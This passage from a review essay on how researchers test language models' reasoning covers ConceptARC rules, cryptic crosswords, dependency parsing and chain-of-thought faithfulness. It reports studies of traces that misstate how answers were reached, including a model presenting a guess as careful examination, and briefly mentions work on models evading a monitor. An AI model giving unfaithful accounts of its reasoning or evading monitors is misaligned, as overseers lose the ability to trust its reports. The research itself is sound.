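The researchers tested the effect of tokens directly with Aya 23, an open multilingual model. With ordinary tokens, it scored 8.7% on the original problems and 5.0% on the respelled ones. With a dash between every two letters, which forces the letters into separate tokens, it scored 5.1% and 4.5%. Khouja and colleagues conclude that tokens alone don't explain the drop, but that is hard to accept because the dashes almost closed the gap. They mainly lowered the score on the original problems, perhaps because the model uses familiar tokens to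 recognise words it knows. Aya 23 got over 90% of answers wrong in every condition, so its results can't settle whether tokens alone explain the drop.

Choudhary and colleagues found that marking the boundaries inside words, as in *nola-ki*, raised the scores of the better models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier. So models have difficulty dividing words into parts. But finding those boundaries is part of the puzzle, and marking them gives away some of the solution, so the improvement can't be attributed to tokens alone.

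Added difficulty can explain only a model's failures, so it doesn't undermine the main finding of the deletion study, where models answered correctly with less information. It is also less of a problem for the translation study, because the Mandarin words keep their normal spelling, and therefore their normal tokens, and the definitions use everyday English. The agreeing and conflicting definitions differ mainly in whether the model must override a meaning it has already learned.

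## Can a model state the parse or the rule behind its answer?

When researchers change the words of a question, they have to infer a model's method from which answers it gets right. They can also ask the model to state its rule or parse, and grade that separately from the answer. Sometimes the model gets the answer right but the rule or parse wrong, or the reverse.

### Rules for grid puzzles

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three reasoning models the ConceptARC grid puzzles. The models had to state a rule as part of each answer, and people graded the rules. In the workshop study discussed earlier, a model judged the reasoning traces for these puzzles. ConceptARC has 160 puzzles, each involving a simple concept such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle has three test grids, making 480 tests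 in all. In the text version, a grid is a table of digits, each standing for a colour.

In one puzzle, the examples show several shapes, and the designers' rule is to remove the top one and the bottom one. The three models' rules for it fall into the researchers' three classes:

| Class | What it means | Rule for this puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Fits the examples and uses the designers' concept | Remove the topmost and bottommost regions (Claude Sonnet 4) |
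| Unintended | Fits the examples in some other way | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Incorrect | Doesn't fit the examples | Remove all the smallest shapes (o3) |

Gemini's rule works for every example, but its output grid was wrong. A model can also get the right answer using an unintended rule. In a puzzle where the answer is the colour in the middle of a line, Claude chose the second-lowest of the least frequent digits, which happened to be the right colour.

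With text grids and a Python tool, o3 produced the correct grid 75.6% of the time, slightly more often than people in an earlier study (73%). But for about 27% of its correct grids, o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

The human figure is uncertain because the annotators couldn't classify 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. The true share could be anywhere from 7% to 26%. People also saw coloured images, so they had no digits to sort. Nobody has tested whether they would take the same shortcuts with text.

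The published percentages also reveal how often each kind of rule came with a right grid in the text version:

| Stated rule | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 96% | 95% | 77% |
| Unintended | 55% | 54% | 36% |
| Incorrect | 35% | 16% | 24% |

Models produce many more wrong grids when their rule misses the concept, even if the rule fits the examples. The rule may not be the whole cause, because these puzzles may also be harder in other ways.

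If a model produces the right grid but states an incorrect rule, its success is spurious, unless it misdescribed what it did. An unintended rule is harder to judge because it fits all the examples, and nothing in a table of digits shows that the digits' numerical order is irrelevant. The model has arguably solved the puzzle it received, though not the one the designers intended. But its rule may fail on a new grid. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude took the bottom shape to be the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That rule works for the examples and all three test grids, but only because of how those shapes are drawn.

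When Beger and colleagues also replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" in two related test sets, GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They suggest that training has fitted such models to the digits. That is plausible, but a grid of punctuation marks may also be harder for a model to read, as respelled words may be.

### Text and images

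The models also attempted the puzzles as images. This table gives the share of all 480 tests on which each model produced the right grid and the share on which it stated the intended rule:

| | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

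Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overestimate a model's grasp of the concepts in text and underestimate it in images. Accuracy did not overestimate Claude's grasp in text, since Claude stated the intended rule for text puzzles as often as o3 did, although its grid accuracy was 20 percentage points lower. Formatting explains a little of that gap, since accepting grids in other formats raises Claude's score to 59.2%.

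With images, the models often misjudged the grid's size, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. The researchers found these errors in 49% of o3's classifiable answers and 77% of Gemini's. A test that graded only the grids would therefore have missed most cases where Gemini found the right rule.

The grading seems fairly reliable. Four annotators classified the same 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average (kappa = 0.70). The models were less consistent. When the researchers ran 48 text tests three times, the overall rates barely changed. But a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases, so one stated rule is a poor guide to how the model will approach the same puzzle next time.

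### Ten tests of the same rule

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (November 2026) checked rules in another way in a larger study, *ConceptARC at Scale*. They wrote a program that generates puzzles for the same 16 concepts and used it to make 1,600 new ones. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. A rule that works only by coincidence is less likely to solve all ten grids than to solve one.

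The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If, on each puzzle, it either knew the rule and applied it perfectly or solved none of the grids, both figures would be close to 63.5%. If it had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles. The results fall between these two cases, so the model seems to have a reliable method for some puzzles and an unreliable one for many others.

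This seems to make one correct grid even weaker evidence that the model had the right rule. But the study didn't grade stated rules, and a model with the right rule can still fail one of the ten grids. If it made mistakes on 5% of grids, it would solve all ten only about 60% of the time.

The number of examples also seems to matter, because fewer unintended rules fit when there are more examples. A small network that the researchers trained from scratch fully solved 2% of the puzzles after training on three examples of each, and 58% after training on 24.

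Mondorf and colleagues also examined how models represent the puzzles internally. In 73% of comparisons, the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B represented two puzzles that need the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, more similarly than two that need different operations. Chance is 50%. For puzzles that share a concept, the figure was 64.5%. So a model that misses the designers' concept may still have its own abstraction, organised around what to do to the objects. The researchers haven't shown that the model uses this organisation to solve the puzzles.

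### Cryptic crosswords

Cryptic crosswords are unusual because each clue contains two routes to its answer. Andrews and Witteveen (2024), in *Proving that Cryptic Crossword Clue Answers are Correct*, give this example:

> arrived with an artist, to get optical device (6)

The definition is "optical device", and the 6 is the number of letters. The rest is wordplay. "Arrived" gives CAME and "artist" gives RA (for the Royal Academy), which together make CAMERA.

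A solver could also get CAMERA from "optical device" and the number of letters, without noticing the wordplay. Exact-match scoring would give this solver the same mark as one who worked out the wordplay. To tell them apart, a researcher can ask each solver which words are the definition and how the wordplay works.

*What Makes Cryptic Crosswords Challenging for LLMs?* (Sadallah, Kotova and Kochmar, 2024) tested ChatGPT, Gemma 2 and Llama 3, which did badly at explaining how cryptic clues work. The models picked out the definition in 19% to 41% of clues and solved between 2% and 16%, depending on the model, the clues and the prompt. They named the type of wordplay correctly 20% to 44.5% of the time. The five types were equally common, so the lowest score, which Llama 3 got by answering "hidden word" every time, is no better than chance.

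Even when given the answer, the models explained it poorly. ChatGPT wrote that rearranging "pan" and adding "to cook cheese" makes "parmesan".

Models now solve these puzzles better than almost anyone. In *Darmok*, Chatterjee (2026) describes entering a multi-model system in the *Times* Crossword Championship on October 10, 2026. The system solved all seven puzzles without an error and finished each round faster than every human competitor. GPT-6 Astra later worked on the same puzzles alone and completed all 21 attempts perfectly.

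The championship marks only the grid, so these results don't show how the models used the wordplay. A definition and a few letters from crossing answers are often enough to solve a clue. In Chatterjee's experiments, knowing at least three letters raised the chance of solving a clue by 33 to 50 percentage points.

Crossing letters aren't always enough to determine an answer, though. In a *Times* grid, 40% to 50% of the letters in each word have no crossing answer. Some answers also have two accepted spellings, such as PAUPERISE and PAUPERIZE. If the letter that differs has no crossing answer, the wordplay has to decide between them. A separate score for such clues would therefore measure the use of wordplay better than a score for the whole grid.

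A model can also identify the type of wordplay correctly and still give the wrong answer. For "Ropes tied tight and put down again (9)", two of the models proposed REPOSITED, an anagram of "ropes tied". The answer is REDEPOSIT, which has the same letters and fits "put down again". Those models would have received full marks on a test that asked only for the type of wordplay.

Chatterjee also tested whether stating the structure helps. The usual prompt asked for the definition, the type of wordplay and an explanation along with the answer. Across 463 clues and two models, removing the definition and wordplay fields changed accuracy less than rerunning the same prompt did. But these models reason before they write the final response, so they could have worked out the structure there anyway. Asking for an explanation did discourage guessing, and some answers that would have been wrong became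 timeouts.

### Writing a formal parse

For ordinary sentences, the most direct approach is to ask the model for the parse. Linguists often use a dependency parse, which links each word to the word it depends on, called its head. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", "cat" depends on "meowed", "dog" depends on "chased", and "chased" depends on "cat". In the usual notation, each word is numbered in order, and the parse lists the number of each word's head. The parse of this sentence is 2, 7, 6, 5, 6, 2, 0, where 0 marks the main verb.

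Coppola (2026), in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*, reports that GPT-4o, given no examples, got only 12.4% of heads right, against 91.3% for the Stanford parser, a conventional program. But GPT-4 did better than the parser when he asked it directly about 20 ambiguous phrases, of the kind where "with a telescope" could describe either the seeing or the person seen. GPT-4 chose the right attachment for 19, and the parser for 10.

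The tests are small, date from early 2025 and used different models, so they don't support an exact comparison. But 12.4% is so low that misunderstanding the sentences is unlikely to be the only cause. A model that miscounted one word near the start of a sentence could get nearly every later number wrong, even if it grouped the words correctly.

Other results suggest that the notation causes much of the trouble. *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format* (2025) reports better parses when a model first labels the parts of speech, then finds the heads and then names the relations. In *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models*, Adel, Alhafni and Habash (2026) found that adding one parsed sentence to the prompt raised an open Qwen3 model's score for Arabic by 17.4 points if they chose the sentence at random, and by 32.6 points if they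 chose the one most similar to the test sentence.

A single example sentence can show a model the annotators' conventions, and a similar one may also contain structure that the model can copy, but one sentence can't teach it Arabic grammar. With ten similar examples, the strongest models parsed almost as well as specialised parsers.

In *Scoring Both Directions* (September 2026), Dan gave Claude Opus 5 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 three examples and asked them to turn sentences into graphs and graphs back into sentences. The graphs use Minimal Recursion Semantics, a notation that represents a sentence's meaning as predicates and their arguments. ACE, a program based on a hand-written English grammar, can do both conversions.

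Given a graph, Opus wrote sentences that scored 76.3 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how much of the wording matches the original sentence. A system trained on roughly a million extra pairs scored about the same. When ACE parsed Opus's sentences, the results matched the input graphs almost as well as ACE's parses of the original sentences did, so Opus had mostly preserved the meaning.

Given a sentence, the models did much worse:

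| | F1 for the graph | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 91.0 | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.5 | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 0.6% |

ACE has a large advantage because the reference graphs come from its own grammar and its developers tuned it on these sentences. Many of the models' mistakes also involve names that nobody could guess from knowing English. For one use of "find", the grammar requires "find_v_mental", but the models wrote "find_v_1". Opus got 74% of the names exactly right. If its errors were independent, it would get every name right in a ten-predicate sentence only about 5% of the time, so an exact match rate near zero is unsurprising.

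Opus recovered 84% of the links between predicates it had named correctly, while ACE recovered 95%. These errors are more worrying because, although some may also come from unfamiliar conventions, others could be real mistakes about who did what to whom. Asking the same questions in plain English, as in CenterBench, would be a fairer test.

### What does a failure to state the rule show?

Fluent speakers follow many rules that they can't state. For example, English speakers can shorten "The cat that the dog chased meowed" to "The cat the dog chased meowed", but they don't shorten "The cat that chased the dog meowed" to "The cat chased the dog meowed", which isn't a sentence. The rule is that speakers can drop "that" when it stands for the object of the clause but not when it stands for the subject. Most people have never heard this rule, but a linguist wouldn't conclude that they don't know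 English. Similarly, a model that can't write a parse may still use the sentence's structure when it answers.

There may also be no simple rule to state. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that much of language depends on particular combinations of words. For example, "twice" usually means two times, but to "think twice" is to hesitate. A departure from a tidy rule is therefore not always a sign of ignorance. This argument matters less for questions such as who chased whom, where the grammar settles the answer.

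Failure is more informative when the model has used the notation correctly elsewhere. If it correctly parses "The cat that the dog chased meowed" but reverses the roles in the matching sentence about the waiter and the mailman, the notation can't explain the error.

### What does a success show?

A model can have the right rule and still fail to apply it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama 3.1 70B had to decide whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. One prompt told the model to assume the answer was yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. These instructions helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones.

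A model can also compose a rule after it has found the answer. In the ConceptARC study, the stated rule matched the accompanying text grid in 92% to 98% of cases. Beger and colleagues take this as evidence that the rules reflect the models' reasoning. But a rule made up afterward to describe the grid would match it just as well. The earlier example of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which said it carried the 1 when it had added in another way, is a reason for caution.

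Someone can check whether a model's stated rule is valid. Andrews and Witteveen tried to automate this check for crosswords. One model wrote a definition and wordplay for a given answer, another turned them into a short program, and a checker tested each step. For the clue "rudeness about son's computer language", the first model justified the wrong answer RUDE with wordplay for "assistant", a word that isn't in the clue, and the checker rejected it. The correct answer is LISP, which is LIP ("rudeness") around S ("son").

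The checker was unreliable, though. On 100 clues, it favoured the right answer over a similar wrong one in about 40% of cases and the wrong one in about 5%. The rest were ties. It also had loopholes, such as accepting a program that contained only comments.

To test whether a model used the rule it states for one grid, researchers could work out in advance what that rule gives on new grids, including some where the intended rule gives a different answer. A right answer from the model would be weak evidence that it was following its stated rule, but a wrong answer that matched the rule's prediction would be much stronger evidence.

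## Does the written trace show how the answer was computed?

A model can state the right rule, or write out a whole correct reasoning trace, and still reach its answer in some other way. A trace is valid if its steps correctly derive the answer from the question, and faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, whether or not that computation was sound.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) gives a likely example of a valid trace that isn't faithful. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat. The model wrote that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the Southern Hemisphere, so the answer is no. This argument is sound. But when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model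 usually answered no again, now arguing that the two places are too far apart for "south of" to mean much. It answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times. If the model had based its first answer on the hemispheres, it should have answered yes to the second question.

A trace can also be faithful without being valid. Suppose a model calculating 17 × 6 − 2 writes that 17 × 6 is 112 and answers 110. The correct product is 102, and the correct answer is 100. If the model would have answered 100 after writing 102, its answer depended on the written product, so the trace is faithful in that respect despite the mistake.

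Stage labels measure only validity, because an annotator compares the text with the question and never sees the computation. Two models could write the same perfect parse of the sentence about the waiter and the mailman, and their traces would get the same labels at every stage, even if only one model used the parse to find the answer. The other could have selected "the waiter" before writing the parse, because it is the first noun.

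Researchers define unfaithfulness differently. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) counts gaps and contradictions in a trace as a kind of unfaithfulness, though these are also faults of validity. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is fixed, can still be faithful. For example, a model might work out an answer internally and then write down the steps it used.

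### Training on the wrong traces

Puduppully and colleagues, who used a program to check traces for iGSM's artificial arithmetic problems, also trained a model on correct answers paired with traces from unrelated problems. On new problems of up to 15 operations, the range it had trained on, the model answered 82% correctly but never wrote a valid trace. Asked in one problem how many bones a shark has, it wrote three steps about canned peas and canned broth, ending in zero, and then gave the right answer, 11. It wrote almost the same three steps before correctly answering a problem about the animals in a "Newt Nook".

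It would be a mistake to conclude that the irrelevant steps helped. A model that the researchers trained to answer with no trace at all scored 88%. Nearly half of the test problems needed four operations or fewer, and a small network can evidently do those without writing anything down. The longer problems give a different picture:

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
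|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From unrelated problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

On the long problems, the model with unrelated traces did little better than one that always answers zero. Its results show that a model can write a trace that has nothing to do with its answer. The contrast with the first row shows that correct traces help a model reach the right answer once a problem is long enough.

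For the shuffled traces, the researchers randomly reordered only the words and symbols at the start of each training trace. They shuffled whole sentences at a time, so the 10% version scrambled 21% of the text. The model learned to start its own traces with scrambled text, and none of them passed the program's checks, yet it did as well as the model with correct traces. Even with 30% shuffled, it scored 75% on problems with 15 operations, three times as much as the model with no trace.

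A trace can therefore help a great deal without being valid. Nobody can follow the jumbled opening, so the trace fails as a derivation, but the opening may still contain much of the working. In one of the paper's examples from the 30% model, it includes 22, 14 and 13, which are the correct values of the first few quantities, and the first readable step continues from 13.

Models seem to learn to leave out unnecessary steps largely from their training traces. Tian Ye and colleagues, who created iGSM, found that their models calculated only the quantities a question needs, and took this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculate every quantity in the problem. On problems with 15 operations, 60% of its traces included unnecessary steps, compared with 0.1% for the model trained only on traces without them.

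In the other experiment, the researchers asked about a different quantity in the same problem. The model included more steps from the original question when the problems contained more irrelevant material. Among correct answers to problems with 20 operations, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% for the original question to 9.6% for the new one. Depending on the test, 89% to 97% of the unnecessary quantities came from the original chain of calculations, although only 18% to 28% of the unnecessary quantities the model could have added belonged to that chain. Still, about nine in ten correct answers had no unnecessary steps, so the model usually stopped in the right place.

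Puduppully and colleagues note that their models were small and their problems artificial, that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model, and that they didn't measure faithfulness. No measurement is needed for the canned peas trace, because a trace about other objects can't describe how the model counted a shark's bones. Whether the other traces describe how the model computed its answers remains open.

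### Editing a model's own trace

Researchers can edit a trace that a model has already written and see how the model continues, which is less expensive than retraining a large model on bad traces. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this with nine open models. They used 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine had solved, along with science and logic questions. They cut each trace at one of five points, made one of seven changes, and had the model continue eight times. The changes included a wrong step, a false fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of an unrelated trace. They mainly measured how often at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer.

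Most of the models recovered nearly every time. One problem asks for the two-digit number (64) that, with a 5 placed in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times the original number. After the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the condition in the problem.

A model that recovers in this way may still be using its trace. This model responded to the false rule and had room to correct it, and its answer may well have depended on the corrected steps. The models could also already solve these problems, so the results may not hold for problems at the limit of their ability.

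Accuracy dropped most consistently when another model paraphrased the trace so far, even though the paraphrase kept its content. Expressions of doubt such as "let me check" normally appeared in about 15% of sentences, but in only about 8% of those that followed the paraphrase. Seven of the nine models then wrote 22% to 62% less, while the other two wrote far more.

von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressing doubt helps models recover. They tested this on the logic questions by adding the word "Wait" after each change. Early in the trace, it improved recovery from an unrelated opening by 20.5 percentage points, but recovery from a paraphrase by only 3. So the missing doubt probably isn't the whole explanation. The paraphrase also altered every step up to that point, while the other changes altered only the last one.

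A different approach is to make the model answer immediately, before it has a chance to correct anything. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, used it to estimate how much each step affects the answer. The method works as follows:

1. Change the numbers in one step slightly.
2. Stop the trace right after that step and make the model answer.
3. Measure how much the change affects the probability of the answer that the model gave after its full trace.
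4. Do the same again with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too, in case those steps had made this one redundant.
5. Ignore whether each effect is positive or negative, and average the two.

Suppose the change lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when they aren't. The step's score is the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.21. The researchers call a step "decorative" if its score is close to zero, and report the share of steps that score 0.005 or less.

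On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps by Qwen3.6-35B fell below this threshold, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron 3 Super. The widely reported figure that 30% to 60% of thinking steps barely affect the answer comes from these results. Some of these steps look like checks. In one example, when the numbers before a correct check were corrupted, the model gave a wrong answer as if the check weren't there. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

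These figures probably overstate how much of a trace has no effect on the answer. In a ten-step calculation, a model that has to answer after the first step may be unable to work out the result, whatever number that step contains. The step would then score close to zero even if all the others build on it. Consistent with this, later steps tended to score higher. Removing steps has a similar weakness, because a model can often answer from the later steps alone even though it may have needed the earlier ones to write them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture every causal path.

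The score also doesn't show what the model answers instead. Suppose someone edits the trace for the manatee problem, changing the number of manatees in each marsh from 21 to 20. If the model uses that number as the trace implies, it should go on to 20 salivary glands and 15 organs per manatee, and answer 1 instead of 14. An answer of 1 would be much better evidence of faithfulness than a fall in the probability of 14.

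How much a model uses its written trace varies with the model and the task, so no single percentage covers every case. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* reports large differences between tasks. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues found that, on analytical and commonsense questions, models trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model relied heavily on their traces, while other reasoning models and ordinary chat models often wrote theirs after already reaching an answer.

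### Opposite questions, same answer

The question about the Ajay River belongs to one of 4,834 pairs of questions in which the correct answer to exactly one question is yes. Arcuschin and colleagues asked each of 15 models every question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy was at least 50 percentage points higher on one question than on the other, the model leaned towards yes or no on similar questions, and its mistakes went in that direction.

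GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 13.5% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.4%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. Earlier versions of the study reported rates from 3.2% to 19.6%, but ambiguous questions had inflated those results.

A model may also contradict itself because different wordings lead it to recall different facts, such as two release dates for the same film. In about half of the unfaithful pairs for a typical model, the facts changed but the type of argument didn't, so recall could be the cause. Recall can't explain the roughly 18% of pairs in which the facts stayed the same but the model argued differently, as it did about the river. The researchers also found that the models' internal activations partly encoded the leaning towards yes or no before the reasoning began. They consider this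 preliminary evidence that the leaning comes before the argument.

A low rate doesn't prove that a model's traces are faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues measured only whether the model's answers and arguments were consistent, which they call necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model that got every answer right using a method it never wrote down would have a rate of zero.

The same paper reports another kind of unfaithfulness that is harder to distinguish from bad reasoning. In one competition problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find the whole numbers *n* for which an equation has solutions. It tried a single example for *n* = 2, found that it failed, and wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. Its answer was correct. The researchers call the step unfaithful partly because the model recognised it as invalid in a separate conversation. The step makes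 the derivation invalid, but if the model guessed from the one failed example, the trace shows fairly accurately where the answer came from, and is misleading mainly because it presents a guess as an examination.

### What a model represents and what it uses

To find out how a model computes an answer, researchers eventually have to look inside it. One method is to train a probe to read a property such as the subject of a sentence from the model's activations, but the model may not use what the probe finds. Take a tiny network that receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and stores both in its hidden layer:

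hidden layer = (*a*, *b*)

output = 1 × *a* + 0 × *b*

A probe can read *b* perfectly from the hidden layer, but changing *b* there never changes the output because the network gives it no weight. Only a causal intervention like this one shows that the network doesn't use *b*.

Much of the evidence about syntax comes from reading models' internal representations, as with the attention heads that Denning and colleagues found and the probes for grammaticality. This evidence makes it hard to argue that models lack grammatical information, but it doesn't show that they use that information to answer a question.

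Ding's intervention shows more, because replacing the representation of "the deer" changed what the model wrote next. But a model can use structure for one purpose and not another. BERT, for example, failed HANS even though it could distinguish subjects from objects.

A model can also use structure and shortcuts together, as Lindsey and colleagues found when they traced two routes that a model used to get from "Dallas" to "Austin". So asking whether a model used the grammar or the association for the waiter and the mailman may be misleading. A better experiment would suppress each in turn and measure how much the answer changes.

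*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) shows that what researchers can read in a model's reasoning can differ greatly from what the model uses to answer, though its tasks are arithmetic and logic, not grammar. The study covers small models that reason in vectors instead of words, feeding six internal vectors back into themselves before answering. One question asks how long Carmen takes to solve three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. When the researchers translated the vectors into their closest words, they found the two subtotals, 30 and 40, and the answer, 70. Depending on the model, they could recover a complete expected solution for 65% to 93% of the arithmetic problems the model answered correctly.

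On two sets of logic questions, however, the models almost always gave the same answer without any vectors. Earlier researchers had interpreted the vectors on such questions as a search along several paths at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't rule out that some search takes place, but the models didn't need the vectors to do well. On the arithmetic problems, the models did need at least some of the vectors, so the steps the researchers decoded there are more likely to be ones the models used to compute the answer.

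Interventions can also change whether a model uses a step in its written trace. Zhao and colleagues took the average difference between a model's activations on high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added it to the activations for a step with a planted error that the model had ignored. On one set of competition problems, this turned a right answer into a wrong one in 55% of cases for a small Qwen model, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size. The effect was weaker for a Llama model, at about 18% compared with about 4% for the random change. The text of the trace was the same in every case, so a reader could not have told from it whether the model was using the step.

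### The dispute over reading traces as thought

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that people should stop treating traces as a record of thinking. They agree that writing a trace improves a model's answers but deny that users can rely on what the trace seems to mean. They suggest that a trace may work like an addition to the prompt. For any task, some extra text will make a correct answer more likely, and that text need not make sense to a person. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that writing a trace resembles mumbling to yourself to jog your memory.

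Their best evidence comes from mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with half a billion parameters to find paths through 30-by-30 grids. The training traces were logs from A*, a standard search algorithm, listing the cells it had considered and the estimated distances. Models trained with logs from different mazes did about as well as those trained with the matching logs, and often better on unfamiliar types of maze. In iGSM, by contrast, training on unrelated traces gave little of the benefit of training on correct ones.

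Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed right and wrong logs. Kambhampati and colleagues think this suggests that a consistent pattern in the logs matters more than what the logs mean. Further training that rewarded correct paths raised accuracy without reliably making the logs more valid. Models trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long logs for grids with no walls, so a long trace isn't a reliable sign of a hard problem.

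They also worry about misplaced trust. In a study they describe, people who saw a trace or a summary of it were more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw only the answer.

They go too far when they argue that "aha" in a trace can't mark a sudden realisation. Their reason is that a model has no internal state that changes in this way, and the word only adds one more token. But the model's activations might represent a mistake in the earlier text before it writes "aha", and this could cause it to write the word. Probes and interventions could test whether this happens.

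Others hold that a model has to do some of the computation for hard problems in the trace. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so a model can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps before it produces the next token. To carry out more, it has to write something down and build on it. Puduppully and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Scott Emmons and colleagues, who found that models struggle to evade a monitor on tasks that require a trace.

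The iGSM results support this view well. With unrelated traces, the model solved at least 82% of problems with up to seven operations, but only 20% of those with 15. With correct traces, it solved 99% of the 15-operation problems. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the mazes turned out differently because an unfamiliar maze has a new layout in a grid of the same size, while a longer arithmetic problem needs more steps in sequence. The same distinction may explain why rows of dots worked nearly as well as a real trace in a 2024 experiment. A model can work on the parts of that task in parallel, but dots don't seem to replace reasoning in which each step depends on the last.

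Sceptics reply that a trace can be necessary and still be wrong. At 23 operations, the iGSM model clearly needed its trace, yet nearly a third of its correct answers came with an invalid one. This is strong evidence against the view that a necessary trace must be a correct derivation. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the trace contains real computation, since the only error in many of those traces was a wrong input whose value happened to be right or made no difference.

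Much of this evidence comes from small models, and much of it from one group, since Kambhampati is an author of both the maze and iGSM studies. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects to drawing broad conclusions from toy models. He was writing about another Arizona State University paper, which used a far smaller model, but his two main objections could apply here too. The models may be too small to reason, and their tasks may require only computation, with no opportunity to notice a mistake and try something else.

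The first objection is a good reason not to assume that large models behave the same way. The second applies better to iGSM than to the mazes, where the search has to consider dead ends. Goedecke also calls "Wait" the most important token in reasoning models, and von Recum and colleagues' experiment supports the idea that it can help. But Kambhampati and colleagues could accept that result too, because "Wait" can improve the answer without being a record of the model's thinking.

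Outsiders can't easily test the most advanced models directly, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their raw traces. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons like a human, and that anyone can read the chain of thought behind its 2026 proof about unit distances. But the text OpenAI released was a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Mathematicians can use it to judge the argument, but not to determine whether the original trace was faithful.
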